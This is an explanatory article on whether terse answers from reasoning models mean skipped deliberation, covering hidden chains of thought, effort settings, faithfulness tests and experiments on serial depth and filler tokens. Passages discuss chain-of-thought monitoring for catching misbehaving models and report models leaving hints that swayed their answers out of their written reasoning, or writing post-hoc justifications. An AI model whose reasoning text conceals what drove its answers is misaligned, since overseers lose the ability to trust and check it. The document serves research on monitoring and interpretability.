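# Fast, confident answers from reasoning models: whether they reflect skipped deliberation

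## What happens when a model answers without showing its work

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before giving a final answer. The main model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT, Claude and Gemini) now work this way. Yet users often get a confident answer of a line or two, with no visible working. The model may have made a snap judgement, it may have written several pages of working that the user never saw, or the question may have been so easy that working would have added nothing.

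Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce each token, the model runs its whole network once, in what is called a forward pass, over the question and whatever it has already written. The network has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass allows only a fixed number of computing steps in a row, however hard the question. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, where the model can build on it.

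The chain of thought is the text between the question and the final answer, whether or not the user sees it. A direct answer has no chain of thought before it. According to *Thinking*, a developer guide from Anthropic, a model that answers directly has "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". The guide calls this answering "in a single pass", which is slightly loose, since even a direct answer takes one forward pass per token. But a bare number is only a token or two long, so the model has very little room to work through the problem.

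### Four routes to the same answer

Anthropic illustrates its guide with a small arithmetic problem, finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the largest whole number that divides both). Euclid's method solves it by repeated division. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Each division needs the remainder from the one before, so the steps have to come in order, which makes this a good small example of the problems people want reasoning models for.

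Suppose a user asks this and sees only "21". One possibility is that the model wrote out all three divisions and the company withheld them. This is hidden thinking, and it is the default on Anthropic's newer models. The reply contains a "thinking" block with an empty text field, followed by the answer. A developer can ask for a readable version, but gets a summary written by a different model.

The model may also have written very little without being told to stop, producing a line such as "Euclid, 21" or no chain at all. Current models vary the length of their working with the request, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that a simple factual question may get a reply with no thinking block. When the chain is empty, the model answers directly, though it was free to write more.

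Thinking may also be absent because someone switched it off. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a setting that disables it, and some of OpenAI's models accept an effort level of "none". It can also be off without the user or anyone else deciding so, since Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists "none" as the default for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Even with the thinking budget at zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google cautions that "reasoning-style text" may still appear in the visible reply. A reply that works through the three divisions before giving 21 contains a chain of thought whatever the setting was, so only a reply of "21" alone counts as a direct answer.

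The last possibility is a model with no reasoning mode, like most chatbots before late 2024. It will write some steps if a user asks, but its developers never trained it to write long chains of reasoning, and it has no setting to make it reason for longer. On this one question, it behaves much like a reasoning model with thinking off. But training on long chains may have changed what a reasoning model can do in a direct answer, so a result about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

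### What the companies show, hide and let users set

The rules below apply to developers, who reach the models through an API (an interface for other programs). A chat app built on the same model can display different information.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show outsiders the raw chain of thought of their main commercial models. OpenAI cites safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse. All three offer summaries. Developers must opt in to receive them from Google and, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from OpenAI. Anthropic sent summaries by default up to Claude Opus 4.6, but its more recent models also require developers to opt in.

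The user's main control is the thinking budget, which is the amount of chain of thought a user or developer requests or allows. It used to be a number of tokens. Now it is usually a named effort level, and what each level permits varies by model, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and the other companies' guides describe.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
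| Summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
| Main control | Effort, from "none" or "low" up to "max" | Effort, from "low" up to "max" | Level, from "minimal" or "low" up to "high"; a token budget on Gemini 2.5 |
| Examples with no off switch | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Examples with an off switch | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5, at high effort or below | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

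The companies' more capable models tend not to let developers turn thinking off, so a terse answer from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 probably doesn't mean that somebody disabled it. The model may still have written little or no reasoning before answering. Anthropic tells developers that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, and the lack of an off switch only means that developers can't force it to.

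The levels also don't strictly control how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" and uses the word "cap" only for a separate limit on total output, which counts the chain and the answer together. Google says that its "minimal" level does not guarantee that thinking is off, and that a model given a token budget may use more or fewer tokens than that. The requested budget is therefore a poor guide to how long the chain will be.

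A missing summary is not good evidence of missing work either. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every thought step carries an encrypted record of the model's internal state, "even when the model performs minimal reasoning", but the readable summary may be empty for several reasons, including the developer's settings. Neither the presence of the record nor an empty summary therefore shows how much reasoning took place.

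Outside researchers who want to read, cut or edit a model's raw chain of thought need an openly released model that exposes it. Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which write their raw chain of thought into a separate "analysis" channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

### Why tokens are a better measure than seconds

Most people judge how long a model "thought" by how long they waited, but the wait also depends on the hardware. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), it is up to 14 times faster than the standard service and produces up to 750 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,024-token chain of thought takes about 1.4 seconds, compared with about 19 seconds at a fourteenth of the rate. The model and its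 working are the same at both speeds, but the faster answer seems more intuitive to the user.

Server load also affects how quickly an answer arrives. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a steadier speed "even during peak demand", which implies that the ordinary service is less steady then. The visible answer also starts arriving sooner when a developer leaves summaries off, because Anthropic's servers skip sending the thinking text. The model still writes just as much, and the developer pays the same.

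Counting the tokens generated avoids these problems, because each token takes one forward pass regardless of where or when the model runs. All three companies report the count to developers, who pay for hidden tokens as they do for visible ones. Hidden reasoning makes up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in OpenAI's sample bill and 312 of 348 in Anthropic's. These examples come from manuals and don't measure typical use, but they show how little of the output a user may see. OpenAI warns that a model can even reach its output limit while still reasoning, in which case the developer is charged and the user sees no answer.

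Token counts work best for comparing answers from one model, because a forward pass through a large network involves far more arithmetic than one through a small network, and different models split text into tokens differently. The count also measures only how much the model wrote. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model asked for the capital of France at low effort returns "The capital of France is Paris", along with a summary of its hidden reasoning. The summary names Paris in its first sentence, and the rest is about how brief and charming the reply should be. The model generated tokens for that reasoning about style, but it is hard to believe that it needed them to find Paris.

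### Three questions and three tests

Asking whether a model skipped its deliberation combines three questions: whether the model computed less, whether its written reasoning (if any) produced the answer, and whether its confidence tracks either of these. For a given model, the token count largely answers the first question. The three answers can differ. For example, a model can write a thousand tokens that don't affect its answer, or answer just as well without writing any.

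A bare "21" includes no measure of confidence and sounds certain only because it has no hedges around it. Researchers usually measure a model's stated confidence by asking for a probability or looking for words such as "probably". Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Researchers have run the most experiments on the question about written reasoning, which also has the most confusing vocabulary. They usually discuss it as a question of faithfulness. Anthropic defines a chain of thought as faithful when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody has a complete independent record of that process to compare the text with, so researchers check for particular signs of faithfulness in three main ways. A chain can do well by one measure and badly by another. Euclid's divisions show how each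 works.

The test for early commitment is meant to find when the model's answer is settled. The researcher cuts the chain after the first division, makes the model answer immediately (this is called forced answering), and compares the result with the answer the full chain leads to. If the model already answers 21, it didn't need to write out the remaining two divisions. This doesn't show that the model knew the answer from the start, because the first division had already produced 147 and the model may have done the rest silently from there. To see what the model can do without writing anything, the researcher has to cut the chain before the first line.

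To find out whether a model's answer depends on a written step, a researcher can change the step and see whether the answer changes. For example, the researcher might replace the first remainder, 147, with 149 and let the model continue from the altered text. Following Euclid's method correctly from that error gives 1, so a model that answers 1 was relying on the text. If the model still answers 21, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The researcher can't tell which from the final answer alone.

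Disclosure is about whether the text leaves out something that influenced the answer. To test it, a researcher adds something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 7. (7 divides both numbers but isn't the largest number that does.) If the model answered 21 without the remark and answers 7 with it, the remark very probably caused the change, and the researcher reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor. Anthropic, which ran experiments of this kind in 2025, compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student mentions the note in their written explanation.

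Suppose the professor's remark leads the model to write a faulty division, which leads it to answer 7. The answer depends on every line of the chain, but the chain leaves out the remark, which mattered most. Or suppose the model starts the chain by saying it will go with the professor, then adds some arithmetic for show. This chain discloses the professor's influence, but the answer doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Calling either chain "faithful" or "unfaithful" without naming the test tells a reader very little.

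Summaries of the research often treat two separate findings as one. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an essay for general readers from a Canadian AI institute, concludes from the hint and editing experiments together that a chain of thought does not faithfully show the model's computation. Yet it also reports that cutting or corrupting the chain greatly reduced accuracy on hard problems and hardly affected it on easy ones, which is evidence that the models were using what they wrote on the hard problems. The hint experiments found that models often fail to mention what influenced their answers, and both findings can be true of the same model.

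## Five views of what a fast answer means

A developer can tell from the token count that a model answered without a chain of thought, hidden or visible, but not what the missing text would have done. Most of the researchers below tried to explain what a chain of thought is for, so their positions on answers without one are partly inferred from those explanations.

### Deliberation is missing

This view starts from the limit on how many sequential steps fit into one forward pass. Nearly all leading language models use a network design called the transformer, in which a result computed in a late layer has few layers left to build on it. The result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as text.

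To do Euclid's divisions without writing text, the network has to find the remainder 147 in some layer, do the second division in later layers, and do the third in layers after those. A long enough problem of this kind needs more layers than the network has. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This matters to them for safety, because they want to catch misbehaving models by reading their reasoning, which works best if the models have to write it down.

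*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formally defines this limit and calls it opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. Within that limit, a transformer can still do a huge amount of work in parallel.

Some writers go further and treat the chain of thought as the deliberation itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, where "intermediate steps that are spoken feed back into reasoning". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which is partly about human judgement, interprets deliberation as "the generation of a long, explicit chain of thought". Under that definition, a direct answer involves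 no deliberation, however good it is.

On this view, a model that skips deliberation is guessing from familiar patterns. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the techniques that led to reasoning models as getting a model to do more than "simply guessing the most likely direct answer". Their paper is an unusual source of support for this view, because they also object to calling the extra text thinking.

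Less serial computation implies a guess only if the question takes more sequential steps than the model's layers allow. Three small divisions might fit within those layers. A model can also answer without deliberating or guessing, as when it recalls that Paris is the capital of France.

### Deliberation is silent

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask you to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would probably do several calculations in your head before writing a result, so someone reading the board afterwards would see only part of your work. The words on the board represent the chain of thought, and each ten-second interval represents a forward pass.

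Levy and colleagues think of the text as stored state, meaning whatever the next pass needs to continue. They write that "the bulk of each cycle's computation does not need to be externalized". They illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each of which depends on the ones before it. One version writes down every number. Another calculates two at a time and writes down only the second, so it records half as many numbers and still reaches 42. By the same reasoning, a short chain of thought could come from a model that does more work per token, and a direct answer could be the extreme case.

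*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to expect models to do work they don't write down. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a long division while different parts of the network recall the answer as a memorised fact, place it in the eight times table and compute the division. A single written explanation can follow only one of these routes. The paper cautions that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

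These two arguments support different amounts of silent deliberation. The argument from Barez and colleagues concerns parallel work, which nobody in this debate denies, but parallel work doesn't get around a limit on consecutive steps. The whiteboard allows several consecutive steps, but only as many as fit into one interval. So people who think deliberation is missing and people who think it is silent can agree about how the network operates and disagree only about how much deliberation fits into an interval.

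What a fast answer means could change with the design of the network. Some experimental designs feed a model's internal state straight back in as input, without turning it into words first. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the amount of serial work openly released models can do without writing it down has grown slowly, roughly in line with their number of layers, and that such designs could increase it greatly. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in the depth of their computation. If that is right, Astra can do more unwritten serial work before a fast answer than GPT-4 could, but not vastly more. Korbak and colleagues accept that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally.

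### The text is often narration

On this view, the missing text wouldn't have affected the answer much. The model settles on an answer early and then writes a justification for it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. Amii's essay calls models "unfaithful narrators for their own internal processing". Barez and colleagues think post-hoc rationalisation happens especially when a model leans towards an answer before it starts writing.

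Part of the argument is that there are usually several ways to reach an answer. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for square roots, or match the question to similar ones from its training. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought makes no difference, because the model can still reach 12 another way. This redundancy also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since the model may have been using the line before it was deleted.

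In training, developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer, so the chain of thought "only needs to be useful to the model", according to *Reasoning Theater* from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" when a model's activations already point to its final answer but the text still reads as if the model were undecided. It stresses that the term does not accuse the model of deceit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about a tool that puts a model's internal states into words, repeats a more general warning from the researcher Šekrst that people treat text that accompanies a process as a report on the process, even when nothing in the training made it one.

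In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restart a model many times from each point in its chain of thought and record how often it reaches the right answer. For many responses the rate is high from the first step, and they describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". These rates show that the outcome was predictable. They are weaker evidence that the model already had the answer than they seem, because each restart lets the model write out the rest of its reasoning. A model that always does Euclid's divisions correctly would get the same high rate, even if it needed to write down every one of them.

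The claim that little is lost without a chain of thought also has less support than it appears to. Levy and colleagues deny that the text explains the answer, but they call it "an important part of the process" that produces it. Kambhampati and colleagues say it is beyond dispute that models do better with such text. They suspect it works like a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever it means to a human reader. As support, they cite models they trained on working from the wrong problems, which did as well as or better than models trained on the correct working. If they are right, deleting the text could greatly reduce accuracy even though a person can't learn anything reliable from reading it.

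The other half of the view is also disputed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* first appeared in 2025, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replied to it the same year. The reply claims in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. If so, a failed disclosure test is not enough to show that the text is narration.

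### It depends on the difficulty

Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might reason in writing. It may be unable to do the task otherwise (necessity), or it may simply tend to write its reasoning down (propensity). They claim necessity only for difficult tasks, where "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working memory". On an easy question, the written reasoning may be only a habit that the model could drop without losing anything. Goodfire studied when models settle on their answers and came to a similar conclusion, that "models genuinely reason through hard problems, but coast through easy ones".

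Even Barez and colleagues, the best-known critics of treating chains of thought as explanations, take seriously the argument that on demanding tasks the text is part of the computation, "a human-legible trace" of it. They worry that a model might switch between using the text to reason and using it as decoration, and they recommend judging task by task which it is doing.

In this argument, a problem is difficult if the model needs many steps to solve it, each depending on the one before. Running Euclid's method on two enormous numbers is difficult in this sense, though easy for a patient person with a pen, because it takes a long run of divisions that must be done in order. A network may recall an obscure fact in a single step, even if most people don't know it. Difficulty also depends on the model, since a large model may remember something that a small one has to work out. Testing this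 view therefore requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of it, because if "difficult" just means that the model fails without writing out its reasoning, the view is true by definition.

A short answer is poor evidence that a question was easy, because models don't always write as much as a question requires. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a network they had trained to solve complicated mazes. When they gave it an open space with no walls, where the path was trivial, it often produced extremely long working. The opposite error could also occur, with a model answering a hard question briefly because it misjudged its difficulty.

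### Confidence comes from somewhere else

People who hold this view think confidence is a feature of how an answer is written, and that models learn how to write answers separately from how to work them out. They therefore don't take a bare "21" as evidence that the model checked its answer, and they are wary of assuming that the model is sure.

None of the researchers above defends this view directly, though Levy and colleagues come closest. They point out that training shapes the answer for people or other programs to read as a solution, while the reasoning text only has to help produce that answer. One could infer from this that a model could learn to write a firm answer after pages of doubt, or after no working at all, if training favoured firm answers.

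Kambhampati and colleagues say that when a model writes "aha" in its reasoning text, nothing has happened inside it that corresponds to a person's sudden realisation. The next forward pass differs only in having one more token as input. The model may write "aha" because people do. If so, it could write "certainly" and "without doubt" for the same reason. The researchers also worry that reasoning in a human style leads people to trust wrong answers.

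Goodfire's work gives some reason for doubt. Its researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's answer from its activations, and found that the probes' confidence was well calibrated. Words such as "wait" were also more common in responses where the probes' confidence was lower. A model's activations therefore contain information about how likely it is to be right, and some of this information shows up in the text. But the probes' confidence isn't the model's stated confidence, and a model might not use this information when asked to state its confidence as a percentage.

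Stated confidence can also rise with the amount of thinking even if thinking has no direct effect on it. If longer reasoning makes a model more accurate, and its stated confidence follows its accuracy, then confidence will rise with the length of the chain. To find out whether thinking also affects confidence directly, a researcher would have to compare long and short chains on questions where the model is equally accurate.

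### Which views can be true together

Most of the people named here hold more than one of these views. Korbak and colleagues think that written reasoning is necessary for hard tasks and optional for others, and that models may come to do more of their reasoning silently. Goodfire finds that written reasoning is narration on easy questions but helps the model reach its answer on hard ones. The view about confidence is compatible with any of the others, since it doesn't concern how the model reached its answer.

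Some of the remaining conflict is over how to define deliberation. If a model does three divisions internally, two people could agree on every detail of what it did and still disagree about whether it deliberated, because one counts only written reasoning and the other counts anything the network computes.

The views disagree mainly about hard questions. If a direct answer involves no deliberation, accuracy should collapse as the number of dependent steps grows, whereas it should hold up for longer if the deliberation happens silently. One way to test this is to add filler tokens (meaningless tokens placed before the answer). They let the network do more work in parallel but carry no results back to the early layers, so they shouldn't help much if the network lacks sequential steps. The narration and difficulty views agree about easy questions and conflict only if models also settle their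 answers early on hard ones.

Silent deliberation and narration are harder to tell apart, because an answer that stays the same when the text is changed is consistent with both. The best clue is when the answer forms. If the model is narrating an answer it had from the start, a probe should detect that answer at the beginning of the chain and find little change afterwards. If the model is deliberating silently as it writes, the answer should become detectable partway through the chain, but before the text states it.

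The predictions below are for each view taken alone and in a strong form.

| View | Direct answers, with no text | Forced answering and probes during the chain | Changing a written step | Disclosure of a hint | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation is missing | Accuracy falls quickly as dependent steps are added | The answer forms only as the steps appear | The answer changes | No clear prediction | Should be lower without text, if it follows accuracy |
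| Deliberation is silent | Accuracy holds up over several dependent steps | The answer takes shape ahead of the text | The answer often survives | Hints often go unmentioned, since most of the work is unwritten | Can be high and well calibrated without text |
| The text is narration | Little accuracy is lost | The answer is there at or near the start | The answer survives | The text leaves out the hint and gives other reasons | Longer text gives no better grounds for confidence |
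| It depends on difficulty | Little is lost on easy questions, much on hard ones | Early on easy questions, late on hard ones | The answer survives on easy questions and changes on hard ones | Hints that take work to use appear more often than simple ones | Thinking improves it mainly on hard questions |
| Confidence is separate | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Follows training more than the amount of thinking |
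| **Where they part** | How many dependent steps fit without text | Whether answers to hard questions also settle early | Whether the content of a step matters on hard questions | Whether an omission shows that the text is narration | Whether thinking affects confidence when accuracy is equal |

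## How much a model can work out without writing anything down

A model can deliberate before giving a direct answer only if enough consecutive steps fit into one forward pass. Theorists have proved what a transformer can't do in one pass as problems grow without limit, and experimenters have measured what particular models can do on problems of ordinary size.

### What the theorems prove

The proofs treat the network as a circuit made of simple components called gates, each of which combines several inputs into one output and passes it on. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so size measures the total work and depth measures how much of it has to happen in sequence.

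Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier finding that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth, built from gates that can count, can solve it for inputs of every length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of that length. Merrill and Sabharwal study what else the transformer can solve if it writes some tokens first, which depends on how the number of tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

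| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | Adding numbers and keeping the remainder |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n | No known reasoning problem where this helps |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do | Tracking a machine's state as it reads its input |
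| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

The results in the last two rows are for a slightly modified transformer. They follow from a proof that this transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. Ignoring constant factors, writing 10 tokens of working therefore adds very little in theory, while writing 1,000 tokens, the length of the input, adds a lot.

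Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One layer was enough to tell whether a sum is odd or even, which a network can work out in parallel. The other three tasks, such as squaring a number repeatedly, seem to need consecutive steps. Networks without written steps either failed at these or needed many layers, while shallow networks solved them by writing out steps.

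Theorists have proved some of these limits and only conjectured others. Li and colleagues proved that a network that rounds its internal numbers to a fixed precision can't compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects without writing anything down. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input, and in that case the same conclusion depends on a conjecture that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

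The bigger limitation for ordinary questions is that these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. They imply that a given network must eventually fail on a serial problem, but that could happen after five steps or five thousand. The positive results show only that some setting of the network's weights would work, and training may not produce it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662 at the longest input it accepts. The steps counted are elementary operations such as adding two numbers, and each layer contains many of them, so a bound of 11,662 doesn't mean the model can reason through that many steps. The general bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the amount of text adds only 20 to it, or less than 0.2%, so filler tokens add hardly any depth.

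### Counting dependent steps

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, test models on nested arithmetic such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % means the remainder after division. The first two operations, 1 + 3 = 4 and 15 % 7 = 1, don't depend on each other, so a network could do both in the same layers. The subtraction, 4 − 1 = 3, needs both results, and the multiplication, 3 × 2 = 6, needs the result of the subtraction. The expression therefore has four operations but only three dependent steps.

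*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) includes a problem that does take four dependent steps: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? Doubling 51 gives 102, subtracting 21 gives 81, tripling that gives 243, and subtracting 79 gives 164. The steps are dependent because each operation needs the result of the one before.

A problem can need fewer sequential steps than the obvious method takes. Adding a hundred numbers one at a time takes 99 steps, but adding them in pairs, then pairing the sums, and so on takes only seven rounds. Theorists call a problem inherently serial only when no method with a fixed number of sequential steps solves it at every input length.

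### How many steps models manage

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this limit in small transformers that they trained from scratch. The task amounts to tracking an object through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation out of 60. Without writing anything down, a network with two layers could track about 8 rotations, one with four about 30, and one with eight about 110. Adding more rotations to the input didn't extend these limits. Networks that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were right every time in tests of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give.

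The networks tracked far more rotations than they had layers, probably because rotations can be grouped. A network can combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results. Tracking 110 rotations in eight layers therefore doesn't require 110 steps that each depend on the one before.

He and colleagues also prove a theorem about trained transformers. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can't score above the ceiling, whatever its training. For long series of rotations, the ceiling is chance, but if the network's precision can grow, this result again relies on the unproved conjecture.

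They then gave the rotation task, in words, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When it could write a full chain, the largest, Qwen3-32B, named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain, or with filler in its place, none of the models scored above 3% at any length. They probably failed because their training hadn't taught them to do the task silently, rather than because they had too few layers. Four rotations is far fewer than a four-layer network managed, and the Qwen3 models did equally badly on two easier versions of the task, which fixed-depth networks can in principle solve at any length. The paper instead interprets the failure as the theory holding at scale.

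Even the small networks trained only on this task failed to learn a method available to them. On one of the easier versions, they scored 25% at the longest length without a chain of thought, although a fixed-depth network could in principle score 100%. A network can therefore learn to compute far less in one pass than is possible for it, and the theorems only address what is possible.

On ordinary mathematics problems, the same researchers replaced the reasoning chains of four open reasoning models with filler and made the models answer at once. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition. He and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the remaining accuracy as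 the part solved without any serial computation. A forward pass includes some consecutive steps, and the models may have memorised some of the answers because the problems are public.

Questions that mainly test knowledge need much less writing. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), non-reasoning models limited to 32 tokens of output scored 68% to 95% on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general academic knowledge) and ARC (school science). The limit still allows up to 32 forward passes, as the paper acknowledges, but leaves little room for written working.

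Memorisation is a much weaker explanation for arithmetic with random numbers. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and Baherwani and colleagues generated their 1,000 multiplication problems at random. Without a chain of thought or filler, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 71.8% of the multiplications and 45.8% of the nested arithmetic problems, which contained five to seven operations on random numbers between −99 and 99. A model may have memorised fragments, such as the products of small numbers, but it still has to combine them correctly.

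GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested problems, while at the other extreme the open model Qwen3-235B solved only 11.0%. GPT-5.5's score, if sound, is some of the best evidence that a model can do several steps of work without writing them down, but it is hard to check. The researchers turned off reasoning with a setting and discarded replies that contained visible working, which could have removed some of the harder problems. Some of the operations could also have been done in parallel, so a problem with seven operations may not have required seven dependent steps.

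### What filler tokens add

To test filler tokens, Baherwani and colleagues showed 13 models ten solved examples and a new question, followed by the numbers from 1 to 100 and the word "Answer:". The numbers were the same for every question, so they gave no clue to the answer. The table shows accuracy with and without this filler for five of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
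|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

The paper puts the largest gains at 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. Anthropic doesn't let developers write the start of that model's replies, so the researchers couldn't force it to answer immediately. In one test, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

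A third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, was too easy for most of the models to show any gain, but Qwen3-235B gained from all 17 kinds of filler tested, including lists of animals and the digits of pi. On multiplication, the kinds that helped Qwen3-235B most when the prompt included solved examples hurt it most when the prompt had none. Filler can also change how a model behaves, not just what it can compute. A list of animals cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped using the short-answer format and produced very long outputs. Training Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler produced no benefit that lasted into later tests.

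A model that does better with filler may be using the extra passes to think about the question, and the effect of the filler's placement seems to support this. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised it by only 1.6. In a transformer, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can't use filler that precedes the question to work on it.

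However, Baherwani and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B by preventing the filler positions from receiving information from anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. The prompt contained no solved examples. The model solved 57.3% of the multiplications without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler, and 60.7% when the filler positions were cut off from the question. Extra work on the question at those positions therefore can't explain this gain. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or that the change in the tokens' positions matters.

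This gain was less than four points, in one model on one task, so it doesn't show what produced the ten-point gains in Opus 4.5. But it does mean that an improvement with filler is not enough to establish silent reasoning. Establishing that requires examining what the network does at the filler positions.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues did this for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their simplest task requires one fact and one addition, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on this task and from 31% to 61% on equation problems like the one about ab and da.

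The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see what the models were computing. They passed the internal state at each layer and position through the model's own output stage, which converts a state into a token prediction. On problems that required recalling two numbers and adding them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

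Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also tested whether changing it would change the model's answer. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. While the model was answering one question, they replaced its stored results at the filler positions with those from the other question. The other question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of pairs it became the model's answer.

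On two-fact problems, one of the numbers was readable in at least 15% of examples at each of 12 filler positions. Transplanting only those positions had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler, while transplanting only the other 41 had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models use intermediate results stored at filler positions. Most transplants didn't replace the answer, so the models must also rely on other information. The experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from the stored results.

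The equation problems are the most useful for judging silent deliberation, because the steps must be done in order and the model can't recall the random numbers from training. Even without filler, the values appeared in order through the layers of a single pass, ending with the answer. So DeepSeek V3 can do a few dependent steps silently, though it got the right answer less than a third of the time.

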